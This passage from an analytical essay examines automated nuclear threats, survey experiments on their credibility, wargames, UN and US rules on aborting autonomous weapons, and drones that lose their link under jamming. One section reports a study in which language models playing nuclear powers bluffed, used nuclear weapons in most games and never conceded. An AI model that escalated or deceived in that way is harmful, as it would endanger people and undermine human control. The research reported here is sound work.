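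*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from three survey experiments in Britain. The experiments tested an idea close to Schelling's, that a nuclear threat becomes more credible when a computer will carry it out, and that its targets then become more willing to give in. Schwartz and Horowitz registered their predictions before collecting any answers, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

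### Russia invades Estonia

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and his army has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is committed to defend. In the mildest version, Putin warns NATO not to attack his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft, and says Russian radar and satellites could detect such an attack. He does not mention using nuclear weapons.

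In the other two versions, Russia explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, he has announced that artificial intelligence will launch the weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft, and respondents read that a computer would make the final decision. British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

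The survey measured the threat's credibility by asking respondents to estimate the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. Respondents also rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they would support Britain joining its allies in crossing it. They were also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line.

| Sample | Was the final decision-maker named? | Perceived chance of nuclear use, automated against human-controlled | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived chance of accidental use |
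|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK adults, September 2023 | Yes | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% against 10.9% strongly opposed defying it | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | No | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant | Support about 9 points lower | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

In the first study, all 800 people read the vague warning and then, at random, one of the two explicit threats. Mentioning nuclear weapons had a large effect by itself. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 per cent. People also became less willing to give Estonia military help that would not have crossed his line. They held back more than the threat required, whereas an attacker may look for actions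 just below a trigger.

Automation then nearly doubled the share who strongly opposed defying Putin, but 42 to 47 per cent still supported defying him under either explicit threat. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support to Britain's treaty commitment and to a suspicion that Russia was bluffing. Greater belief in the threat explained only about a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to defy it.

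They had also expected an automated threat to backfire by making people more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. It had no significant effect on any of these. Fear was already high and support for disarmament already low after any nuclear threat, so the answers could not change much.

### Removing the sentence about the final decision

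Schwartz and Horowitz worried that the first study's statement about a computer making the final decision was unusually strong, so they left it out of the second study, along with the matching statement about Putin. Respondents still read that the response was automatic, but they were not told whether anyone could stop it.

This is the closest the experiments come to varying whether a threat can be stopped once triggered. People still found the automated threat more credible than the human-controlled one, but they were no longer significantly less willing to defy it. These results might suggest, but do not establish, that automation makes people believe a threat and the lack of an override makes them obey it.

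The two studies cannot establish that the wording mattered. Schwartz and Horowitz randomly assigned people to threats within each study, but not to one study or the other. They recruited the two samples five months apart, and opinions about Russia or AI could have changed in between. The second study's estimate also pointed in the expected direction but was too imprecise to rule out chance. Suppose the first study had found a gain in compliance of 8 points and the second a gain of 4, each with a margin of error of 5 points (invented figures). Only the first gain would be statistically significant, but the difference between them would be 4 points with a margin of error of about 7, which is no evidence that the wording mattered.

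The automated version also differs from the human-controlled one in ways other than who decides. It adds a second public announcement by Putin, which might make the threat more convincing whether a person or a computer carried it out. Its trigger is also broader, because it mentions a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft without saying that either must be directed at Russian forces in Estonia. A careful reader could imagine the computer reacting to an exercise in Norway, so the loose wording may explain some of the 13-point rise in the perceived risk of an accident.

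A better test would keep the trigger and the announcements the same and randomly tell respondents that Putin could cancel the launch, that nobody could, or that intelligence agencies did not know whether anyone could. It would also need many more respondents, because responses to two forms of automation probably differ less than responses to a computer and a president.

### MPs who yielded without believing more

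The members of parliament read both explicit threats, in random order and in the second study's softer wording. With only 117 respondents, comparing each MP's two answers gives a more precise result than splitting the MPs into groups. But the MPs could see what the researchers had changed, so some may have adjusted their answers accordingly, and others may have repeated their first answer to be consistent. Schwartz and Horowitz cite earlier research suggesting that such effects are usually small.

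The MPs thought nuclear use was almost equally likely under both threats, yet fewer supported defying the automated one. The difference was nine percentage points, a net shift of ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. On the full seven-point scale, the average moved by only 0.18 points. If automation had no effect, a gap of about nine points would still occur by chance in about one in 50 surveys of this size, so the result is suggestive but needs repeating.

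The shift, if it is real, is hard to explain with the accept-or-reject inequality. An increase of half a percentage point in the chance of nuclear use should sway only someone who was almost exactly undecided. The risk of an accident makes the shift even harder to explain, because complying protects a country only from the launches that defiance would cause. Under human control, the MPs put the risk at 38.5 per cent if NATO crossed the line and 26.3 per cent if it did not, so staying behind the line lowered the risk by about 12 points. Under automation, it lowered the risk by about 11 points, so on these figures automation should have made the MPs very slightly bolder.

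In the first study, too, automation made the public more willing to comply. It raised the perceived chance of deliberate use by 12.3 points and of accidental use by slightly more, so it did not make compliance any safer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident may encourage the target to back down. Backing down for that reason would make sense if it led Russia to switch the system off, but the scenario includes no such promise.

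Their first explanation for the MPs' answers is uncertainty. An MP might give 39 per cent as a best guess in both cases but feel less sure of it when an unfamiliar machine makes the decision. Suppose one MP is confident that the chance is 39 per cent, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 9 or 69 per cent. Both expect the same average loss, but many people would prefer to face the known chance. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

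Schwartz and Horowitz compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of eternal damnation is enough reason to believe in God. But if nuclear war counted as an infinite loss, any chance of it would justify backing down, whether Putin or a computer made the decision. Ordinary dislike of uncertainty explains the difference between the two threats better than infinite stakes do.

They also mention that nobody can bargain with a computer. This may be the most important part of the explanation, because it affects the value of defiance even if the chance of nuclear use is unchanged. A government facing Putin might order one air strike, watch his reaction and then negotiate. If it faced an automatic system, it might not get to make another decision after the first strike.

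Their other, political explanation is that an MP who abandons Estonia has to defend that choice to voters, and an unprecedented machine may be a better excuse than another Russian threat. In that case, automation would help an aggressor by making surrender easier to justify, even if nobody found the threat more believable.

Researchers could test these explanations. If uncertainty matters, MPs asked for a range instead of a single figure should give a wider range for the automated threat. If excuses matter, the effect should shrink when MPs advise the government in secret. The surveys included neither test. In a later article, Schwartz and Horowitz describe the changes in attitude as "meaningful but modest" and note that many respondents did not change their views.

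### From an opinion to a decision

The MPs risked nothing by defying Putin in a survey. They answered alone, without intelligence briefings or allies, and Russia could not respond to their choices. Few of them would make this decision in a real crisis, although they could restrain or encourage the ministers who did. The public's views matter because they can also influence politicians. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when they learned that voters favoured it.

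The surveys also stated that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on, which removed a difficulty a real government would face. Taken literally, this should have put the chance of a launch close to 100 per cent, allowing for faults, but the MPs put it at 39 per cent. They may have expected a hidden override, doubted that the system would work or discounted the intelligence, and the survey cannot separate these possibilities. Their estimate is far below the certainty on which Wu's argument depends, and just below the 40 per cent at which the attacker in the earlier example, with 40 to gain and 100 to lose, would break even.

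Putin's threat is meant to protect an invasion, whereas most proposals for automatic retaliation are for responding to an attack on the country that owns the system. Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to make threats more credible in both cases. But a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own cities is already easy to believe, so automation may add little. It could add more for a country whose leaders and communications might not survive the first strike, a case the surveys did not include.

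### People playing with autonomous weapons

Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that NATO use wargames to prepare for automated nuclear threats. In a wargame, players have to deal with the other side's response, which a survey cannot reproduce.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND Corporation report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes an early experiment. People played governments in a future crisis in East Asia in which autonomous weapons were common. They changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, much as a leader might announce that a response is now automatic. The speed of the systems then led to escalation the players had not intended.

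The signal and the accident therefore had the same source, because a system that acts without waiting for its owner can both frighten an opponent and start a fight nobody wanted. But this was a single exploratory game, with no comparison game where people kept control, so it cannot show how much autonomy changed the outcome. It also predates today's language models and concerned weapons in general rather than an automatic nuclear response.

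Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (2023) ran another set of wargames with players who included military officers, officials and academics. Some players had a secret cyber weapon that worked against the opponent's nuclear command system, and many of them used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had such a weapon went on to launch a nuclear attack. An automatic system meant to remove the temptation to strike first may therefore fail to deter a minority who think they have found a way to switch it off.

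### Language models playing nuclear powers

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, replaced the human players with three language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in scenarios that included a contest over resources, a test of an alliance and fear of a first strike.

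On each turn, each side chose its move without seeing the other's. A model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its real one, so it could bluff. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told it was an accident.

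In 95 per cent of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, meaning alerts, posturing or demonstrations that stop short of using a weapon. Claude used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Payne counted 268 nuclear threats and attacks with an observable reply, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

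Payne concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict as well as prevent one, citing the three games in which each model played itself.

| Players | How credible each side found the other | First nuclear use | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

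The two Claudes treated each other as credible and still escalated quickly, which challenges the idea that credible threats on both sides keep the peace, but this was only one game. The other highly credible pair lasted the full 40 turns, and the pair with low credibility used nuclear weapons soonest. Credibility also varied with the model, so any difference between the games could be due to some other feature of Claude, GPT-5.2 or Gemini.

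In games without a deadline between different models, opponents found GPT-5.2 reliable, but it consistently held back, so they pressed their attacks and it lost every time. This suggests that high credibility deters only when the other side expects punishment. A government that switches on an automatic system is trying to convince its opponents that it will punish an attack without second thoughts.

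GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. The median of its highest escalation level rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. A player that will lose when time runs out has little reason to fear punishment, like the attacker who expects to lose 70 by waiting. However, Payne did not vary the deadline separately from the rest of the scenario, so the change cannot be attributed to time pressure alone.

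Both sides in the tournament made a new choice every turn, so no player faced a threat that its opponent had made irrevocable. The games therefore do not test whether automation makes a threat more convincing. They also do not show what people would do. An earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which Payne cites, found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

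The instructions may also have affected the results. Payne's program told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, so Gemini's remarks about using its unpredictable reputation as a tool may partly reflect that role. The models were also probably trained on a great deal of Schelling and Kahn, so their reasoning in those terms is weak evidence for either man's theories. Their play also can't be checked against a real case, because there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear powers.

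OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all three models, and these might be more cautious or more aggressive. GPT-5.2 behaved differently under a deadline, which suggests that a model's behaviour in one kind of crisis may not predict its behaviour in another.

Players reached all-out nuclear war three times in the tournament. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, once a final nuclear warning and once a wider nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned both into full-scale attacks, which GPT-5.2 could not take back under the game's rules.

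## Rules that require a way to stop a weapon, and drones that lose their link

Governments have been trying to write rules requiring that someone be able to stop an automated weapon after it starts. The US Department of Defense has had such a rule since 2012, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which it rewrote in January 2023.

Under the 2023 version of the directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time, area and other limits that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement" or get more input from the operator before continuing. Designers must also provide clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off. The directive exempts mines, so it would not cover a minefield like the one at Haiphong.

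The first requirement ends an attack that exceeds its limits, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can stop an attack within them. Suppose an officer sends a munition to attack enemy radars in a certain valley during the next two hours. If it finds none in that time, it has to give up or ask for instructions. But suppose it finds one after ten minutes, just as the officer learns that friendly troops have captured the radar. The attack is still within the limits, and he can stop it only if his order reaches the munition. In a Modern War Institute article, Burak Oktenli complains that US policy demands "appropriate levels of human judgment" without supplying a built-in mechanism to guarantee that anyone exercises this judgment before the action is complete.

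In 2023 the United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It comes closer to calling for a way to abort, because it says states should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to respond to unintended behaviour by "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". The declaration is not legally binding, and this safeguard covers only unintended behaviour. It does not cover a missile that flies exactly as its programmers intended towards a target chosen because of a false alarm.

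### The text the UN experts agreed

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to agree on the elements of a possible new instrument. The December 2025 version of the group's running draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained the three kinds of safeguard relevant here.

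Under the draft, states should ensure that autonomous weapons could be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" carry mechanisms that destroy, deactivate or neutralise them. States should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention. Because of the "and/or", a weapon with no radio receiver would have met the first condition if it destroyed itself after an hour. The draft did not set a maximum duration.

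The deactivation clause was still in the text when the group met for the last time. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the meeting on 1 September, lists the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon among the points to keep. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also urged states to keep the detail in the paragraph containing the clause.

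Delegates disagreed about whether people must be able to intervene while a weapon is operating. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one day's debate, records a proposed wording under which people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Israel objected even to the phrase "human judgment and control", because some might read it as requiring continuous supervision. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that the United States had already argued that the phrase was new and not a requirement of the law of war.

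The ICRC's position was closer to Singapore's than one might expect. Its delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They can do some of this beforehand, by choosing where and for how long the weapon operates. However, the ICRC insisted that all the listed measures were a minimum, whereas Canada did not regard them as obligations that already existed or that all had to be met together. Bangladesh feared that wording such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional.

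The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, including one on the manufacture and transfer of weapons that cannot comply with the law.

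The deactivation clause appears to have survived, but the evidence is not conclusive. When the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, went through his last major revisions on 3 September, he mentioned no plan to remove it, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye's statement the next day shows that the neighbouring clause on changing the mission was still in the text. But the chair's later summary mentions only measures for exercising control, not deactivation. If the final wording resembles the drafts, it calls for limits on duration but sets no number, and it allows self-deactivation in place of an abort.

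The agreement also does not oblige anyone to build either one. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations and did not require constant direct human control.

### Two more years in Geneva

The parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the agreed elements. Many wanted to turn them into a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Austria argued in September that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

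At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate supported further expert talks but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Britain and China asked for a new mandate but did not commit to a treaty at the meeting.

The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections had forced several meetings to be cancelled that week, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Because the convention works by consensus, any one of them could have blocked a treaty mandate. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference, according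 to the Turkish broadcaster A News.

The compromise gives the experts until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

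The states that want a treaty could try to negotiate one through the General Assembly, where a majority can decide. They might get a stricter text, perhaps one that requires a way to abort an attack. But the three opponents reported in Geneva, which are among the states most likely to build these weapons, could decline to join.

### Who launches and who can stop

The Geneva talks concern conventional weapons. Governments have made separate promises about nuclear weapons, nearly all about who decides to launch them. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people, not artificial intelligence, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls such commitments encouraging but notes that they are not binding.

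States have found it easier to agree in principle than to agree on a text. In 2022 France, Britain and the United States promised in a UN working paper to keep people involved in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the first draft of the 2023 political declaration contained almost the same sentence, but that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. In late 2025 more than 110 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which called for human control. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it.

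In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress did not pass a stronger bill, introduced in 2023, that would have denied federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

A president who launches missiles because of a false warning keeps every one of these promises, because he made the decision himself and officers carried it out. He still cannot recall the missiles. US doctrine, as Shanahan summarises it, includes decisions on the "termination, destruction, and disablement" of nuclear weapons among the tasks of command, but the president has no equipment to carry out such a decision once a missile is in flight.

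An automatic launch can be reversible. In 1958, American bombers could take off on a warning and still turn back. A strict ban on automatic launches might have prohibited that procedure while allowing a missile that nobody can recall. To reduce the harm from mistaken launches, governments would have to commit to measures that work after the launch order, such as fitting an abort mechanism, despite the old fear that an enemy might steal the abort codes.

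Shanahan worries more that, in the minutes before a launch order, AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems may shape what a leader believes without the leader knowing. He thinks a ban on automated launch authority is relatively easy to write, and in 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. If AI's influence makes an attack look certain to the leader, the human decision gives less protection than the pledges suggest, and being able to abort the strike would matter more.

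### How jamming removes the abort

Operators can already abort some conventional weapons after launch. The American company AeroVironment makes the Switchblade, a small munition that circles before diving on its target, and advertises a "wave-off" feature that lets the operator call off the dive. Israel Aerospace Industries makes the same claim for its larger Harop, which India used against Pakistani air defences in May 2025. The operator needs a working link to do this with either weapon.

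A typical attack drone sends video to its pilot, who sends steering commands back by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, which favours a defender who puts the jammer next to the target. Suppose the drone is 10 kilometres from the pilot and 100 metres from the jammer, and both transmitters have the same power. The noise reaching the drone is then 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as strong as the pilot's commands. As the drone descends, hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal.

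The pilot is therefore most likely to lose the link in the last seconds of the attack, when the camera is finally close enough to show that the lorry is an ambulance.

Jamming also wastes drones. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. An army needs an average of nearly seven drones per hit at a 15 per cent success rate, but fewer than one and a half at 75 per cent. That difference gives designers enough reason to move targeting on board, even if soldiers don't object to rules on human control.

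The simplest onboard system takes over only at the end of the flight. The pilot marks a target while the link works, and software then tracks it in the video and steers towards it. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 such kits under a Pentagon contract, and said they could follow a moving target from up to a kilometre away. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 36 seconds. If jamming cuts the link just after the pilot marks a vehicle a kilometre away, nobody can call off the attack during those 36 seconds, even if the soldiers inside climb out and surrender.

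Other designs leave the choice of target to the drone as well. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using a small commercial computer. It could also navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, so it relies less on satellite signals. The report comes from Russia's enemy and does not show how well the drone distinguishes a tank from a tractor. If the drone works as described, a pilot who loses the link can no longer choose the target or abort the attack.

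Both armies now also fly many drones that stay connected to the pilot by a thin fibre-optic cable, which unrolls behind the drone and is immune to radio jamming. The pilot can see the target and steer the drone away until the moment of impact. But the length of the cable limits the drone's range, the weight of the spool reduces the explosives it can carry, and branches or wreckage can snap the fibre. Designers still have to decide what the drone will do if the cable breaks.

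### What the drone does next

| Default after losing the link | If the target was right | If the pilot wanted to abort | Other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to the target | The attack can succeed | Nobody can stop it | The software may switch to a similar-looking object |
| Circle and wait | The attack comes late, if at all | He can abort if the link returns | The battery runs down, or the enemy shoots the drone down |
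| Return to the launch point | The attack fails | The attack stops | A live warhead flies towards its own crew, and the enemy may follow it |
| Land or ditch | The attack fails | The attack stops | A civilian may find the explosives |
| Self-destruct | The attack fails | The attack stops | Fragments fall on whoever is below |

When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields on 1 June 2025, it chose to let some drones continue after they lost their link. Its security service had smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries. The service later said that some had lost their signal and continued along planned routes with the help of AI, and that their warheads had exploded automatically on reaching the targets. The case for continuing was unusually strong because a parked bomber on a military airfield is valuable, easy to recognise and unlikely to stop being a valid target within a minute.

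A drone that loses its link can return home only if it can determine its position, and jammers often disrupt satellite navigation at the same time as the radio link. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Belarus, Russia's ally, claimed that some had gone off course because of jamming, while the Polish government called the incursion deliberate. As with the BrahMos missile, radar alone could not show whether the incursion was intentional.

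A drone's default response to a lost link can also be very easy to change. ArduPilot, free autopilot software that drone builders in many countries use, has settings that let the owner choose whether a drone that loses its radio signal goes home, lands or continues its mission. So an inspector who examines a drone before a war learns little about what it will do a week later. States could require drones to carry self-destruct charges and count the charges, but they would still have to trust that the software would use them.

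### Drones under the existing rules

These rules do not clearly stop an army from using a drone that finishes its attack after losing the link. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, even if that operator cannot contact it after launch. The operator intended the weapon to finish the attack, so the duty to stop or ask for input does not arise. The 2012 version dealt with lost links directly, but it only barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets when communications failed.

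The UN text probably does not cover such a drone. On the last day of the talks, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its main purpose. But he distinguished between a category of targets, within which the system selects its own targets, and a specific group that people have selected, such as a particular formation of vehicles. A weapon that chooses within a category counts as autonomous, but the chair's explanation implies that a weapon that can only pursue a group people have selected does not, even if nobody can stop it.

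If the Ukrainian description is right, the V2U would count. Yet it could meet some of the listed safeguards as designed. Its battery limits how long it can operate and the area it can cover, and it can attack only once because the attack destroys it. The limit on types of target would constrain it, particularly if states accepted the ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. That would make attacks on the wrong targets rarer, but it would not help anyone stop one.

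A rule could deal with the missing abort directly by requiring every armed drone to stop if it loses its link before a person has approved the target. If it loses the link after approval, it could continue only for a stated number of seconds. Armies that face heavy jamming would resist a short limit but might accept a longer one, since a drone that chases the same vehicle for ten minutes is seldom doing what its pilot intended.

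### Waiting for permission

Oktenli proposes a stricter default, in which the system pauses before a high-stakes action and aborts unless a person authorises the action. He would put this check outside the AI, at the point where the weapon acts, and preferably in hardware that the AI does not control. If an enemy fooled the AI with false inputs, the weapon would still lack permission to fire.

But an enemy who cannot fool the AI can try to jam the operator's link. If a weapon stops whenever authorisation fails to arrive, the enemy can stop it by jamming the link throughout the pause for authorisation. The Strategic Air Command accepted a similar weakness in its bombers, which were to turn back if they did not receive the go order, but it expected few of them to miss it. Where jammers cut most links, the same rule would turn back most of the drones.

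Whether that is too high a price depends on the target. Let w be the chance that the target is wrong at the moment the link fails, V the value of destroying a right one and H the harm from destroying a wrong one. Continuing is better than stopping if

(1 − w)V > wH,

which means that w must be below V/(V + H). For the parked bombers, suppose V and H are both 100 (all these figures are invented). The drone should continue unless it is more likely than not to hit the wrong thing. For a lorry on a country road, suppose V is 1 and H is 20, because the lorry may be full of refugees. The drone should then stop unless the chance of a mistake is below about 5 per cent.

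The inequality leaves out how the enemy responds. If jamming cuts the link to 40 drones out of 100, a rule that drones must stop when they lose their link prevents 40 attacks. If the enemy notices and buys enough jammers to cut off 80, the rule prevents 80. Still, when a drone stops, the army loses the drone and some time, while the lorry's passengers, whoever they are, survive. A small drone costs a few hundred dollars, and the pilot can often send another when the jamming ends or switch to one controlled by cable.

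Having a weapon do nothing when it loses its link is safe only if the decision to fire can still be made later. An air-defence battery can't wait. In Singapore's example, the incoming missile arrives within seconds, so a battery that waits for the link to return in effect lets the missile through.

Automatic retaliation is the hardest case for the proposal. Take the attacker who stands to gain 40 from a strike and lose 100 if the defender retaliates, which has a probability of 0.95. Now suppose the defender's leaders must give permission during a pause, and the attacker has a 70 per cent chance of killing them or cutting their communications until it ends. The probability of retaliation falls to 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.29. His expected loss is now about 29, less than his gain of 40, so he attacks. The pause would stop a false trigger, but it also makes a decapitation strike worthwhile again.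 Oktenli wants the strictest check on actions that risk irreversible harm. That is sensible for a drone near a hospital, but a nuclear response carries the greatest such risk and is also where an enemy gains most from blocking permission.

For drones, early permission from the pilot would resolve part of the conflict. He could approve a target from several kilometres out, while the link is good, and the approval could lapse after a minute or if the target moved beyond a set area. Jamming the drone after approval would not save the target, but the drone would ditch if it could not strike before the approval lapsed. Oktenli also suggests varying how freely the drone can act according to what it is about to hit. A jammed drone might then continue against a tank in an open field but stop if its stored map showed a hospital nearby. An enemy could exploit this by parking tanks next to hospitals,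 which some armies do even though the law of war forbids it.

Designers could also make the abort harder to jam than the video. Spreading a slow message over a wide band of frequencies improves the receiver's signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate. An abort needs so little data that it could be sent at 10 bits a second, which over a band of 10 million hertz gives a factor of a million. In the earlier example the noise was 10,000 times as strong as the signal, so the abort would be 100 times as strong as the noise. Video at 5 million bits a second gains only a factor of two over the same band and would be lost.

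A pilot could therefore still stop a drone after losing its video, provided no hill blocks the signal. Without the video, he would need some other reason to stop it, such as a radio call from nearby troops or the picture from a second drone on a cable.
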